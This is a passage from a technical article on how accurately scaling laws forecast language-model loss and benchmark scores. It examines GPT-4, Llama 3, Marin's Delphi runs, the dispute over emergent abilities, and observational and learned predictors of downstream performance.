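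A laboratory that makes several forecasts in private can still publish only the one that proves closest. Suppose its forecasts scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. A single forecast then has an 8 per cent chance of landing within 0.2 per cent. If the laboratory makes ten independent forecasts, the chance that at least one lands that close is 56 per cent. Forecasts from variants of one equation are not independent, so the real advantage is smaller, but readers cannot judge it without knowing how many forecasts the laboratory made.

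Public registration solves this problem only if people also look up the forecasts that missed. Developers can also still intervene in the run, and the forecast gives them reason to retune or restart only when the loss is above it. Hestness and colleagues used their trend lines this way in 2017.

### Projections from 2019

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), Hestness and colleagues extended their learning curves to new targets, publishing a forecast with no planned run to test it. They estimated that reaching the targets would take 33 to 971 times as much data and models 6.6 to 456 times as large. For example, lowering a word-level language model's loss from 3.37 to 2.48 would take 100 times as much text, and cutting an ImageNet classifier's error from 19.4 to 5 per cent would take 81 times as many images.

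Language data sets soon passed these sizes. The largest multiple, for models that predict text one character at a time, corresponds to a little under a trillion words. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, and the largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion in 2024. By then developers were using Transformers instead of the recurrent networks in the projection, and measuring loss on different text with different tokenizers, so no measured loss corresponds directly to the projected ones.

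The largest model of Zhai and colleagues allows a rough check of the projection for images. It was trained on nearly 3 billion web images, more than 2,000 times as many as ImageNet contains, and after fine-tuning it still misclassified nearly 10 per cent of ImageNet's test images. This does not refute the projection, because web images with noisy labels are less useful for training than extra ImageNet images would be. But the projection was probably too optimistic about such a low error, because it used a pure power law with no floor on the error.

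### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts, including one of GPT-4's final loss. For this forecast, OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained in the same way as GPT-4, with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. In the report's plot, GPT-4's final loss is very close to the fitted curve, but the report gives no numerical error.

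The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with tests for checking the answers. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that pass. Across a group of problems, OpenAI fitted:

−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(-k)

A value of 0.69 on the left corresponds to a typical pass rate of 50 per cent. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least occasionally. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

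The forecast for the third-easiest group, the only one plotted, was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the other forecasts were almost as accurate, except on the easiest problems, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI says it registered these forecasts before training ended, but it published them only with the results.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, architecture and data, citing competition and safety. The compute axis in its plots is scaled so that GPT-4's training compute equals 1, and the report does not give the fitted constants for the loss. The result is good evidence that a carefully controlled training process can be predictable over a very long range of compute. But outsiders cannot refit the curve, test a different equation or find out whether OpenAI made other forecasts that failed.

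### Llama 3

For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs and used IsoFLOP curves to estimate the best balance between model size and training tokens. Extrapolating the fit to 3.8×10^25 FLOPs gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The curves became flatter around their minima as compute grew, so Meta expected small departures from the optimum to have little effect on performance and trained a model with 405 billion parameters.

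That model performed well, but Meta trained no other model at that budget for comparison, so its performance does not show whether the recommended split was the best one. The re-analysis by Czech and colleagues favours a larger model trained on fewer tokens.

Meta also forecast the model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. It first fitted a straight line relating the loss on the correct answers to the logarithm of compute, using only the small runs. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models so that the curve covered higher scores. The forecast slightly underestimated the final accuracy.

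This success is less impressive than the 3,800-fold extrapolation makes it seem. The largest model answered more than 95 per cent of the questions correctly, and the S-shaped curve relating loss to accuracy is nearly flat at that level. Even a large error in the forecast loss would have changed the predicted accuracy by only a few percentage points.

### Delphi's recipe and grid

The most open of the large language-model forecasts comes from Marin, a project that develops language models in public. Its Delphi suite (2026) consists of a training recipe, models trained with that recipe on budgets from 3×10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs, and a scaling law that predicts the larger models from the smaller ones.

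The recipe converts a compute budget into a complete model configuration. The architecture follows Qwen 3, an openly released family of language models. The optimizer, AdamH, keeps the overall size of each main weight matrix at its starting value, so the recipe needs no weight decay. The recipe also lowers the learning rate for longer runs by multiplying it by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, this factor is about 0.19.

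Batch sizes also varied widely. Based on the published token and step counts, a 6.7-billion-parameter model in the grid processed 32 passages per update, and the largest model processed 2,048. Poorly scaled settings of this kind had distorted the results of Kaplan and colleagues. A fixed formula avoids hand-tuning the large run, but it has to remain good at untested scales. Marin put a lot of work into the settings. One Delphi sweep covered seven optimizer settings in 3,737 runs, according to Li and Liu (2026) in *Meta Models*.

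Marin fitted the law to 81 runs on IsoFLOP curves with budgets of up to about 3×10^20 FLOPs. One of these runs trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter, so the model was far too large for its budget. Such runs help show the curve's shape on both sides of the minimum. Marin lists 24.96 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens for the target run, about 25 tokens per parameter, which is much closer to the usual ratio.

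### How good the Delphi forecast was

Marin reports that its pre-registered forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the largest run's final loss. That run used about 300 times the largest compute budget in the grid. This extrapolation factor would be smaller if it were measured against the total compute used for the grid and the tuning sweep.

This is stronger evidence than the GPT-4 forecast, even though the extrapolation was shorter, because Marin gives a numerical error and has released the models and plot data. But the 0.2 per cent error is for only one run. Li and Liu examined seven larger Delphi runs left out of the fit and found that Marin's forecasts missed by 0.0182 on average. For losses between 2 and 3, that is 0.6 to 0.9 per cent, which suggests that the headline forecast was among the more accurate ones.

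A team with the same runs but a different fitting method could have missed badly. In the same comparison, a standard fit of the additive equation missed by 0.149 on average, about eight times as much as Marin's own law. The Delphi grid was also one of the four on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found forecasts that differed at least 14-fold in compute, at almost exactly the same extrapolation distance as Marin's forecast.

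Marin trained held-out models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs and repeated some of them with different random seeds. Interpreting an error as small as 0.2 per cent requires repeats, because Choshen and colleagues found that a different seed can change the loss by far more. Well-controlled runs can vary much less, as Ghorbani and colleagues found with translation models. But with only seven runs across three budgets, the spread at any one budget is a rough estimate.

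Marin forecast benchmark scores in two steps, using a method similar to Meta's. It first predicted a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, from compute. It then converted that measure to a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to outside models. The benchmarks were MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The continuous measure is necessary because below about 10^21 FLOPs the scores stay near chance even while the underlying probabilities improve. The conversion adds a source of error that the 0.2 per cent does not include, since the relationship between probability and score may be different for the outside models.

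### Marin's other large runs

Two earlier Marin models show why a fixed recipe matters. Marin started training its 8-billion-parameter model without knowing the best recipe and planned to change it during training. A law fitted to small runs cannot forecast such a run, because nobody knows in advance which recipe the small runs should use. Marin then scaled up the existing recipe to 32 billion parameters and saw many more sudden jumps in loss. These were problems with training rather than failed forecasts. Delphi addressed both problems by fixing the recipe in advance and using query-key normalization, a common way to stabilize a Transformer's attention layers.

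Marin also registered a forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, the model had 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active, and the forecast loss was 2.252. The run's final loss was lower, which is good for the model but still a forecasting error. Counting only losses above the forecast as misses would favour cautiously high forecasts.

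A still larger run, with 535 billion parameters and 23 billion active, gave a less favourable result. Marin's scaling law for this run extrapolated from four smaller ones. In August 2026, Li and Liu archived the law's forecast and their own, which they made with TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables of examples. Over the next 14 checkpoints, Marin's forecast was off by an average of 0.058 and TabPFN's by 0.022.

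TabPFN had an advantage because it also used five measurements from the first 3.84 per cent of the large run. Without them, its error was 0.079, larger than the error of Marin's law. A few early measurements can therefore correct a forecast, but only after the developer has committed to the run. The scoring covers only the checkpoints available on 24 September, which reached 14.6 per cent of training, so it does not test either forecast of the final loss.

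### Particle collisions and driving videos

In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) applied the method to particle physics. Their Transformers classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, into 210 classes. They used the Huber procedure to fit the additive equation to 136 points from runs of at most 3×10^18 FLOPs each, and then trained five larger models.

| Parameters | Compute relative to the largest fitted budget | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
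|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 times | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 times | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 times | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 times | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 times | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The largest error occurred in the shortest extrapolation, so the forecasts did not get worse as they extrapolated further. The loss also changed so little across these five models that guessing 0.77 for all of them would have been wrong by at most about 2 per cent.

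The test extrapolated less far than the 113-fold factor suggests. All five models processed about 3 billion jets, while the fitted runs processed up to 1 billion, so the extrapolation factor for data was three. By the fitted equation, the data term makes up more than 90 per cent of the loss in these models. A factor of three was also too small to determine the loss floor, and Uslu and colleagues found that floor values from 0 to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well.

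The losses of the fitted runs and the larger models were also not directly comparable. The fitted runs saw each jet at most once, so their training loss measured performance on new examples. The larger models made about 2.8 passes through the data, and Uslu and colleagues again used the training loss, which memorization can lower. The close match suggests that this effect was small, but a separate test set would have shown whether it was.

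The five runs also did not test the study's advice on model size. Under the fitted law, the best size for the full data set is 100,000 parameters or fewer, but the smallest of the five models had 16 million. Uslu and colleagues treat that optimum as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best and leave training such a model to future work.

Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, forecast the loss of a 9-billion-parameter model that generates driving videos. Their largest fitted model had 1.1 billion parameters, an extrapolation factor of eight in model size. The fitted law for training on 10 million video clips was:

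L(N) = 0.0595 + 0.1041·N^(-0.2125)

where N is in millions of parameters. It predicted a loss of 0.0746 for the large model, and the forecast was accurate to within 3.6 per cent.

### Converting an error in loss into an error in compute

The forecast's error of 3.6 per cent in the loss is equivalent to an error of more than a factor of two in the number of parameters. The fitted floor of 0.0595 makes up most of the predicted loss, and only the remaining 0.0151 depends on model size. The error is 0.0027, or about 18 per cent of this reducible part. With an exponent of 0.2125, changing the reducible part by 18 per cent requires changing the model size by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5, depending on the direction.

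The same reasoning applies to compute. If L = E + b·C^(-γ), a small relative error δ in the loss corresponds to a relative error in compute of about:

δ · L/(L − E) · 1/γ

Multiplying by L/(L − E) expresses the error as a fraction of the reducible loss, and multiplying by 1/γ converts that into an error in compute. Both factors are greater than 1 for language models, and the first grows as the loss approaches its floor, E.

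Marin's 0.2 per cent error in loss can be converted approximately into an error in compute, using the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted to the Chinchilla data. When model size and data grow in the best proportion, γ equals αβ/(α+β), or about 0.18. At 10^23 FLOPs the predicted loss is 2.03, of which 0.21 is reducible. The formula then multiplies the error by about 53, so 0.2 per cent of the loss corresponds to roughly 11 per cent of the compute. This is only a guide to the size of the error, because Delphi used different text and a different recipe.

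The table uses the same constants to show how much compute it takes to lower the loss by a small percentage at three budgets.

| Training compute | Predicted loss | Reducible part | Compute needed for a 0.2% lower loss | Compute needed for a 1% lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOPs | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.05 times | 1.3 times |
| 10^23 FLOPs | 2.03 | 0.21 | 1.11 times | 1.8 times |
| 3.8×10^25 FLOPs | 1.89 | 0.07 | 1.34 times | 5.2 times |

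A loss forecast that is 1 per cent too low is a modest problem for the smallest models here. At the compute budget of the largest Llama 3 model, reaching the forecast loss would take about five times the planned compute. Percentage errors at different scales are therefore not comparable, and a method whose percentage error stays constant as models grow gets worse at predicting how much compute a given loss requires.

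The conversion also depends on which resource varies. At a fixed number of jets, the 16-million-parameter particle model performed about as well as the fitted law predicts for a 10-million-parameter model. If the number of jets varies instead, the same 0.66 per cent error corresponds to only about 12 per cent of the data. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for GPT-4, because it requires the fitted law's floor and exponent as well as the size of the error.

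## Predicting benchmark scores rather than loss

A laboratory can predict its next model's loss to within a fraction of a per cent without knowing how many programming problems the model will solve. A benchmark score is a count of correct answers, which can stay flat while the loss falls and then rise steeply without any unusual change in the loss.

### How steady progress turns into a jump

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. On a multiple-choice question, a model typically gets the point only if it assigns the correct option the highest probability. If another option has 40 per cent, raising the correct option's probability from 5 to 30 per cent doesn't change the score, but a small further rise can add the whole point.

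Random guessing scores about 25 per cent on a four-option test, so a model that has learned a little may score about the same as one that has learned nothing. Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys keep scores below 100 per cent. Small tests also give noisy scores. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of solving each of HumanEval's 164 problems has an 85 per cent chance of scoring zero. At a pass rate of 50 per cent, the standard error on HumanEval is about 4 percentage points.

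Long answers make the effect stronger. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*). Suppose the answer has 10 tokens and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points to per-token accuracy.

| Compute | Per-token accuracy | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right |
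|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The first two steps add less than 3 points to the exact-match score in the last column, and the final step adds 24. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would have a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero and the next a 55 per cent chance, so a plot might show no progress at first.

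Taking logarithms removes the jump because −log(p^L) = L·(−log p). For a ten-token answer, the negative logarithm of the exact-match score is therefore ten times the per-token value. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast used the logarithm of the pass rate in a similar way. But p^L is exact only if token errors are independent, and in practice they are not. If errors cluster in a few answers, more answers are completely right than p^L implies.

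### The dispute over abrupt abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters.

Another example was Word in Context, a test of word meaning on which even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. The GPT-3 researchers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about five times Chinchilla's compute, later scored well above chance without the architectural change they had suggested.

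Wei and colleagues already recognized that scoring could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They thought this only partly explained the jumps in scores, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which do not require a long answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of metric was the main cause of the jumps. When they scored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by the number of incorrect tokens, instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with scale. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. For LaMDA, another Google model family, they replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, and the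 jumps they examined disappeared.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92 per cent of the abilities others had reported as emerging abruptly in BIG-Bench appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That share is less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those metrics.

These results explain many published jumps, but forecasters still have to convert a forecast of the smooth measure into the score that matters. Someone who needs a correct sum gains little from getting nine digits out of ten right.

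Later work also found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tracked checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

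*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the total change in score by the typical change between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get a value of 8.5, which is below the threshold for a jump even though the last model scores 70 points higher than the one before it.

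### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained small Transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, then tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded.

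As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A study with one run per size would probably show the jump. The runs still fell into two clusters on a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. Depth also had a real threshold, because networks with only one layer failed at every width.

They then tested language models by resetting the final layers of Qwen2.5 models to random values and continuing training, with 80 seeds for each setup. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the training data, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two clusters. One scored near zero because its models did not produce valid multiple-choice answers, and the other scored 25 per cent or more. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around chance or better. The experiment therefore mainly shows how models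 learn the answer format, and is weaker evidence about the knowledge that MMLU is meant to test.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sudden gains within training runs as well. It studied Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size, and linked the gains to the moment a model learns an attention pattern the task requires.

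These results have narrowed the dispute. Scoring rules produce many of the jumps, but some come from training itself, and the model size at which those occur depends partly on chance. Near such a jump, a forecaster needs to predict both the probability that a run succeeds and the score if it does. The experiments that varied the random seed used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much chance matters at scales where laboratories train each model only once.

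### Two steps or one

The most common way to forecast a score is the two-step method that Meta used for Llama 3 and Marin for Delphi. Its S-shaped curve, which converts the loss forecast from compute into a score, has the form:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the floor, a + b is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness. At the steepest point, an error of ε in the loss changes the score by about a·k·ε/4. With a = 70 points and k = 10, a loss error of 0.02 shifts the score by about 3.5 points at that point, but by almost nothing near the floor or ceiling.

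Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted the score directly to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the score, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. Q follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The simple form of the curve assumes that enough compute would give a perfect score, but another version allows for a lower maximum score.

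Researchers at Apple trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. In the main test, they held the ratio of training tokens to parameters at 20, fitted each benchmark's scores on runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOPs, and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance when fitting the power law. The table compares the average errors with those of Caballero and colleagues' broken power law.

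| Benchmark | Power law, points | Power law, relative error | Broken power law, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.7 | 1.3% | 1.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 3.0 | 3.7% | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 9.7% | 8.1 |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 13.4% | 0.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 2.0 | 4.7% | 2.5 |

Error in percentage points is more informative here than relative error. LBPP has the largest relative error only because the models solved about 11 per cent of its problems. SciQ scores were around 93 per cent, so they were easy to forecast. Each equation was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks, but the simple power law did better on average because its largest errors were smaller.

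The two-step method did worse in this study, with average relative errors of 6.4 per cent for an S-shaped second step and 6.7 per cent for a straight line, against 2.0 per cent for the direct power law. Krajewski and colleagues blame errors that accumulate over the two steps. The direct power law's error was higher in the main test, at 4.7 per cent, but this comparison probably covers mostly multiple-choice tasks, for which its error in the main test was about 1.9 per cent.

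Within this single training recipe, several intermediate measures were about equally good at predicting scores. The choice of measure matters much more when models come from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. Loss on ordinary web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement.

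They obtained 0.81 by running each model over worked solutions from stronger models and combining statistics such as how often the model's top guess matched the next token. They weighted these statistics using known scores on other benchmarks, but some models were used for both fitting and testing. A related measure, extrapolated along training runs over an 18-fold range of compute, gave forecasts with about half the error of those based on loss or compute.

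### Fits across published models

An observational scaling law uses models that other people have already trained. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks.

1. Principal component analysis finds a few weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three sums captured about 97 per cent of the variation, and the largest alone nearly 80 per cent.
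2. Within each family, these sums rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Each family has its own slope and starting point.
3. An S-shaped curve, shared by all families, converts the sums into a score on the target task.

They fitted the curve to models with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested it on stronger models, using four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute, because otherwise the fit would have included many models with nearly perfect scores. The table converts their squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

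| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Abilities that seemed to emerge abruptly across a handful of models followed a smooth but steep curve when many more models filled the gaps between them. However, the forecasts from compute are a weak baseline because they pool model families that differ widely in how efficiently they use compute.

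In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues publicly registered their fitted curves, and by September they had checked them on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They report that the curves extrapolated accurately. But each prediction requires the new model's scores on other benchmarks, so the curves could predict Llama 3.1's arithmetic score only after Meta had trained the model. The method is more useful for tests that are expensive to run, such as those where a model acts as an agent over many steps.

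Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what score a developer can expect from a given pretraining budget after further training, such as instruction tuning. They used thousands of published models to estimate, for each level of compute, the score that 98 per cent of models do not exceed. This boundary is also an S-shaped curve, which they fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the next.

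On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. The test covered only levels of compute present in both periods, so it extrapolated in time but not in scale. It was also lenient, since even a flat boundary that ignored compute had an average error of only 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the boundary being tested.

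### What published models cannot separate

In a controlled grid, researchers change the scale and keep the training recipe the same. Among published models, larger ones also tend to be newer, with better data and more elaborate training. Suppose ten times the compute adds 5 points, a year of better practice adds another 5, and typical compute grows tenfold each year. Fitting scores against compute across these models would give a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase, but a laboratory that used this year's recipe with ten times the compute would gain only 5.

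Fitting a separate line for each family helps with this, but it assumes that the family's recipe is the same at every model size. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for differences within families or for contamination, where benchmark questions leak into the training data. Contamination can be hard to detect even by comparing a model's scores across benchmarks, because a model trained on questions from several of them may still fit the usual pattern.

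Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in 90 models by comparing their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME 2025 and the older MATH-500. Models released after the AIME questions became public did slightly better on AIME than expected from their MATH-500 scores, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). This comparison can miss small effects, or leaks that raise scores on both tests.

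Changes in training practice had a far larger effect on mathematics. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. A curve fitted to the early models would have greatly underestimated later mathematics scores, however closely it matched the early data.

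### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Two controlled comparisons seem to contradict each other. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores on 12 benchmarks with an average error of 2 points.

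| | Lourie, Hu and Cho | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46, including BIG-Bench tasks | 12 popular benchmarks |
| Score predicted from | Loss on a validation text | Training compute |
| Models | Existing models from other studies | 130 new models, up to 17 billion parameters |
| Training data | Several collections of text | One fixed mixture, with a separate check on another |
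| Results near chance | Included | Runs less than 5 points above chance left out of the fit |
| Criterion | Close fit to a straight line after a transformation | Error on runs with up to 6.7 times the compute |

The criteria explain much of the difference. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups, depending on whether scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose in an S-shape. They counted the S-shaped trends as irregular because a straight line cannot extrapolate them. Krajewski and colleagues chose an equation that produces such a curve, so it might predict scores on some of those tasks well.

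The 39 per cent also measures in-sample fit, because the study did not test forecasts on held-out runs. Patel and colleagues nevertheless cite it as showing that only a minority of these laws extrapolate reliably. A clean trend could still break at the next scale, and a task with no visible trend might show one over a wider range. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in checkpoints from a second study because their losses were too close together, but the trend was clearer in the Gadre models, which covered a wider range.

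The choice of curve cannot explain other contradictions. CommonsenseQA scores improved cleanly in one study but changed direction in the other, which used a different number of answer options. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the validation text reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. A loss-to-score curve is therefore specific to its test format and validation text.

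Krajewski and colleagues found a similar dependence on the training data. When they trained only on C4, a collection of web text, the models' scores on code and mathematics fell to around chance. They also say that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that differs between tasks.

The two studies are therefore mostly compatible. A short extrapolation in compute can be accurate on popular benchmarks when the recipe is fixed and scores are already above chance. This does not mean that performance on any given task is predictable, and neither study tests the hundredfold or thousandfold extrapolations that developers have made for large models.

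### A trained predictor instead of a formula

Lourie, Hu and Cho also worked with two colleagues on an alternative that does not require choosing an equation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast a language model's scores during training. Its inputs are the model's scores so far, the amounts of compute between them, and the probabilities the model assigns to individual words in a validation text, which an ordinary loss curve reduces to an average.

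Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs, which covered six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and 24 data sets. Each run had scores on 66 tasks. They then gave NeuNeu the first 20 per cent of other runs and had it predict the scores in the remaining 80 per cent. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves that predict score from loss, even though the curves were given the true future loss.

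The test runs included Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that is not a pure Transformer. NeuNeu had the lowest error on these too. The error of the S-shaped curves was about four times as high as on runs similar to those used to fit them. NeuNeu also did well on 13 tasks withheld from its training. Its predicted range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained 77.6 per cent of the true scores, close to the intended 80.

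The averages hide large differences between tasks. On HellaSwag, NeuNeu missed by 0.5 points and the S-shaped curve by 4.0. On BoolQ, NeuNeu missed by 5.3 points and the broken power law did slightly better. The comparison can also be weak. On MMLU, the S-shaped curve's error was 3.6 points, barely better than the 3.9 from always guessing the average score of the training runs.

NeuNeu also had the early scores of the run it was predicting, which the S-shaped curves lacked. A version without any loss information achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement, so most of the gain came from learning how scores develop over a run. Early scores alone were not enough, since a general-purpose learning-curve predictor that used them but had not been trained on language-model runs did about as well as the S-shaped curves.

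NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score on a task 76.6 per cent of the time, against 63.7 per cent for the S-shaped curves. This could help a laboratory decide which runs to continue. But like TabPFN's forecast for Marin's largest run, NeuNeu needs early results from the run itself. Here it needs the first fifth, so it extrapolates at most fivefold.
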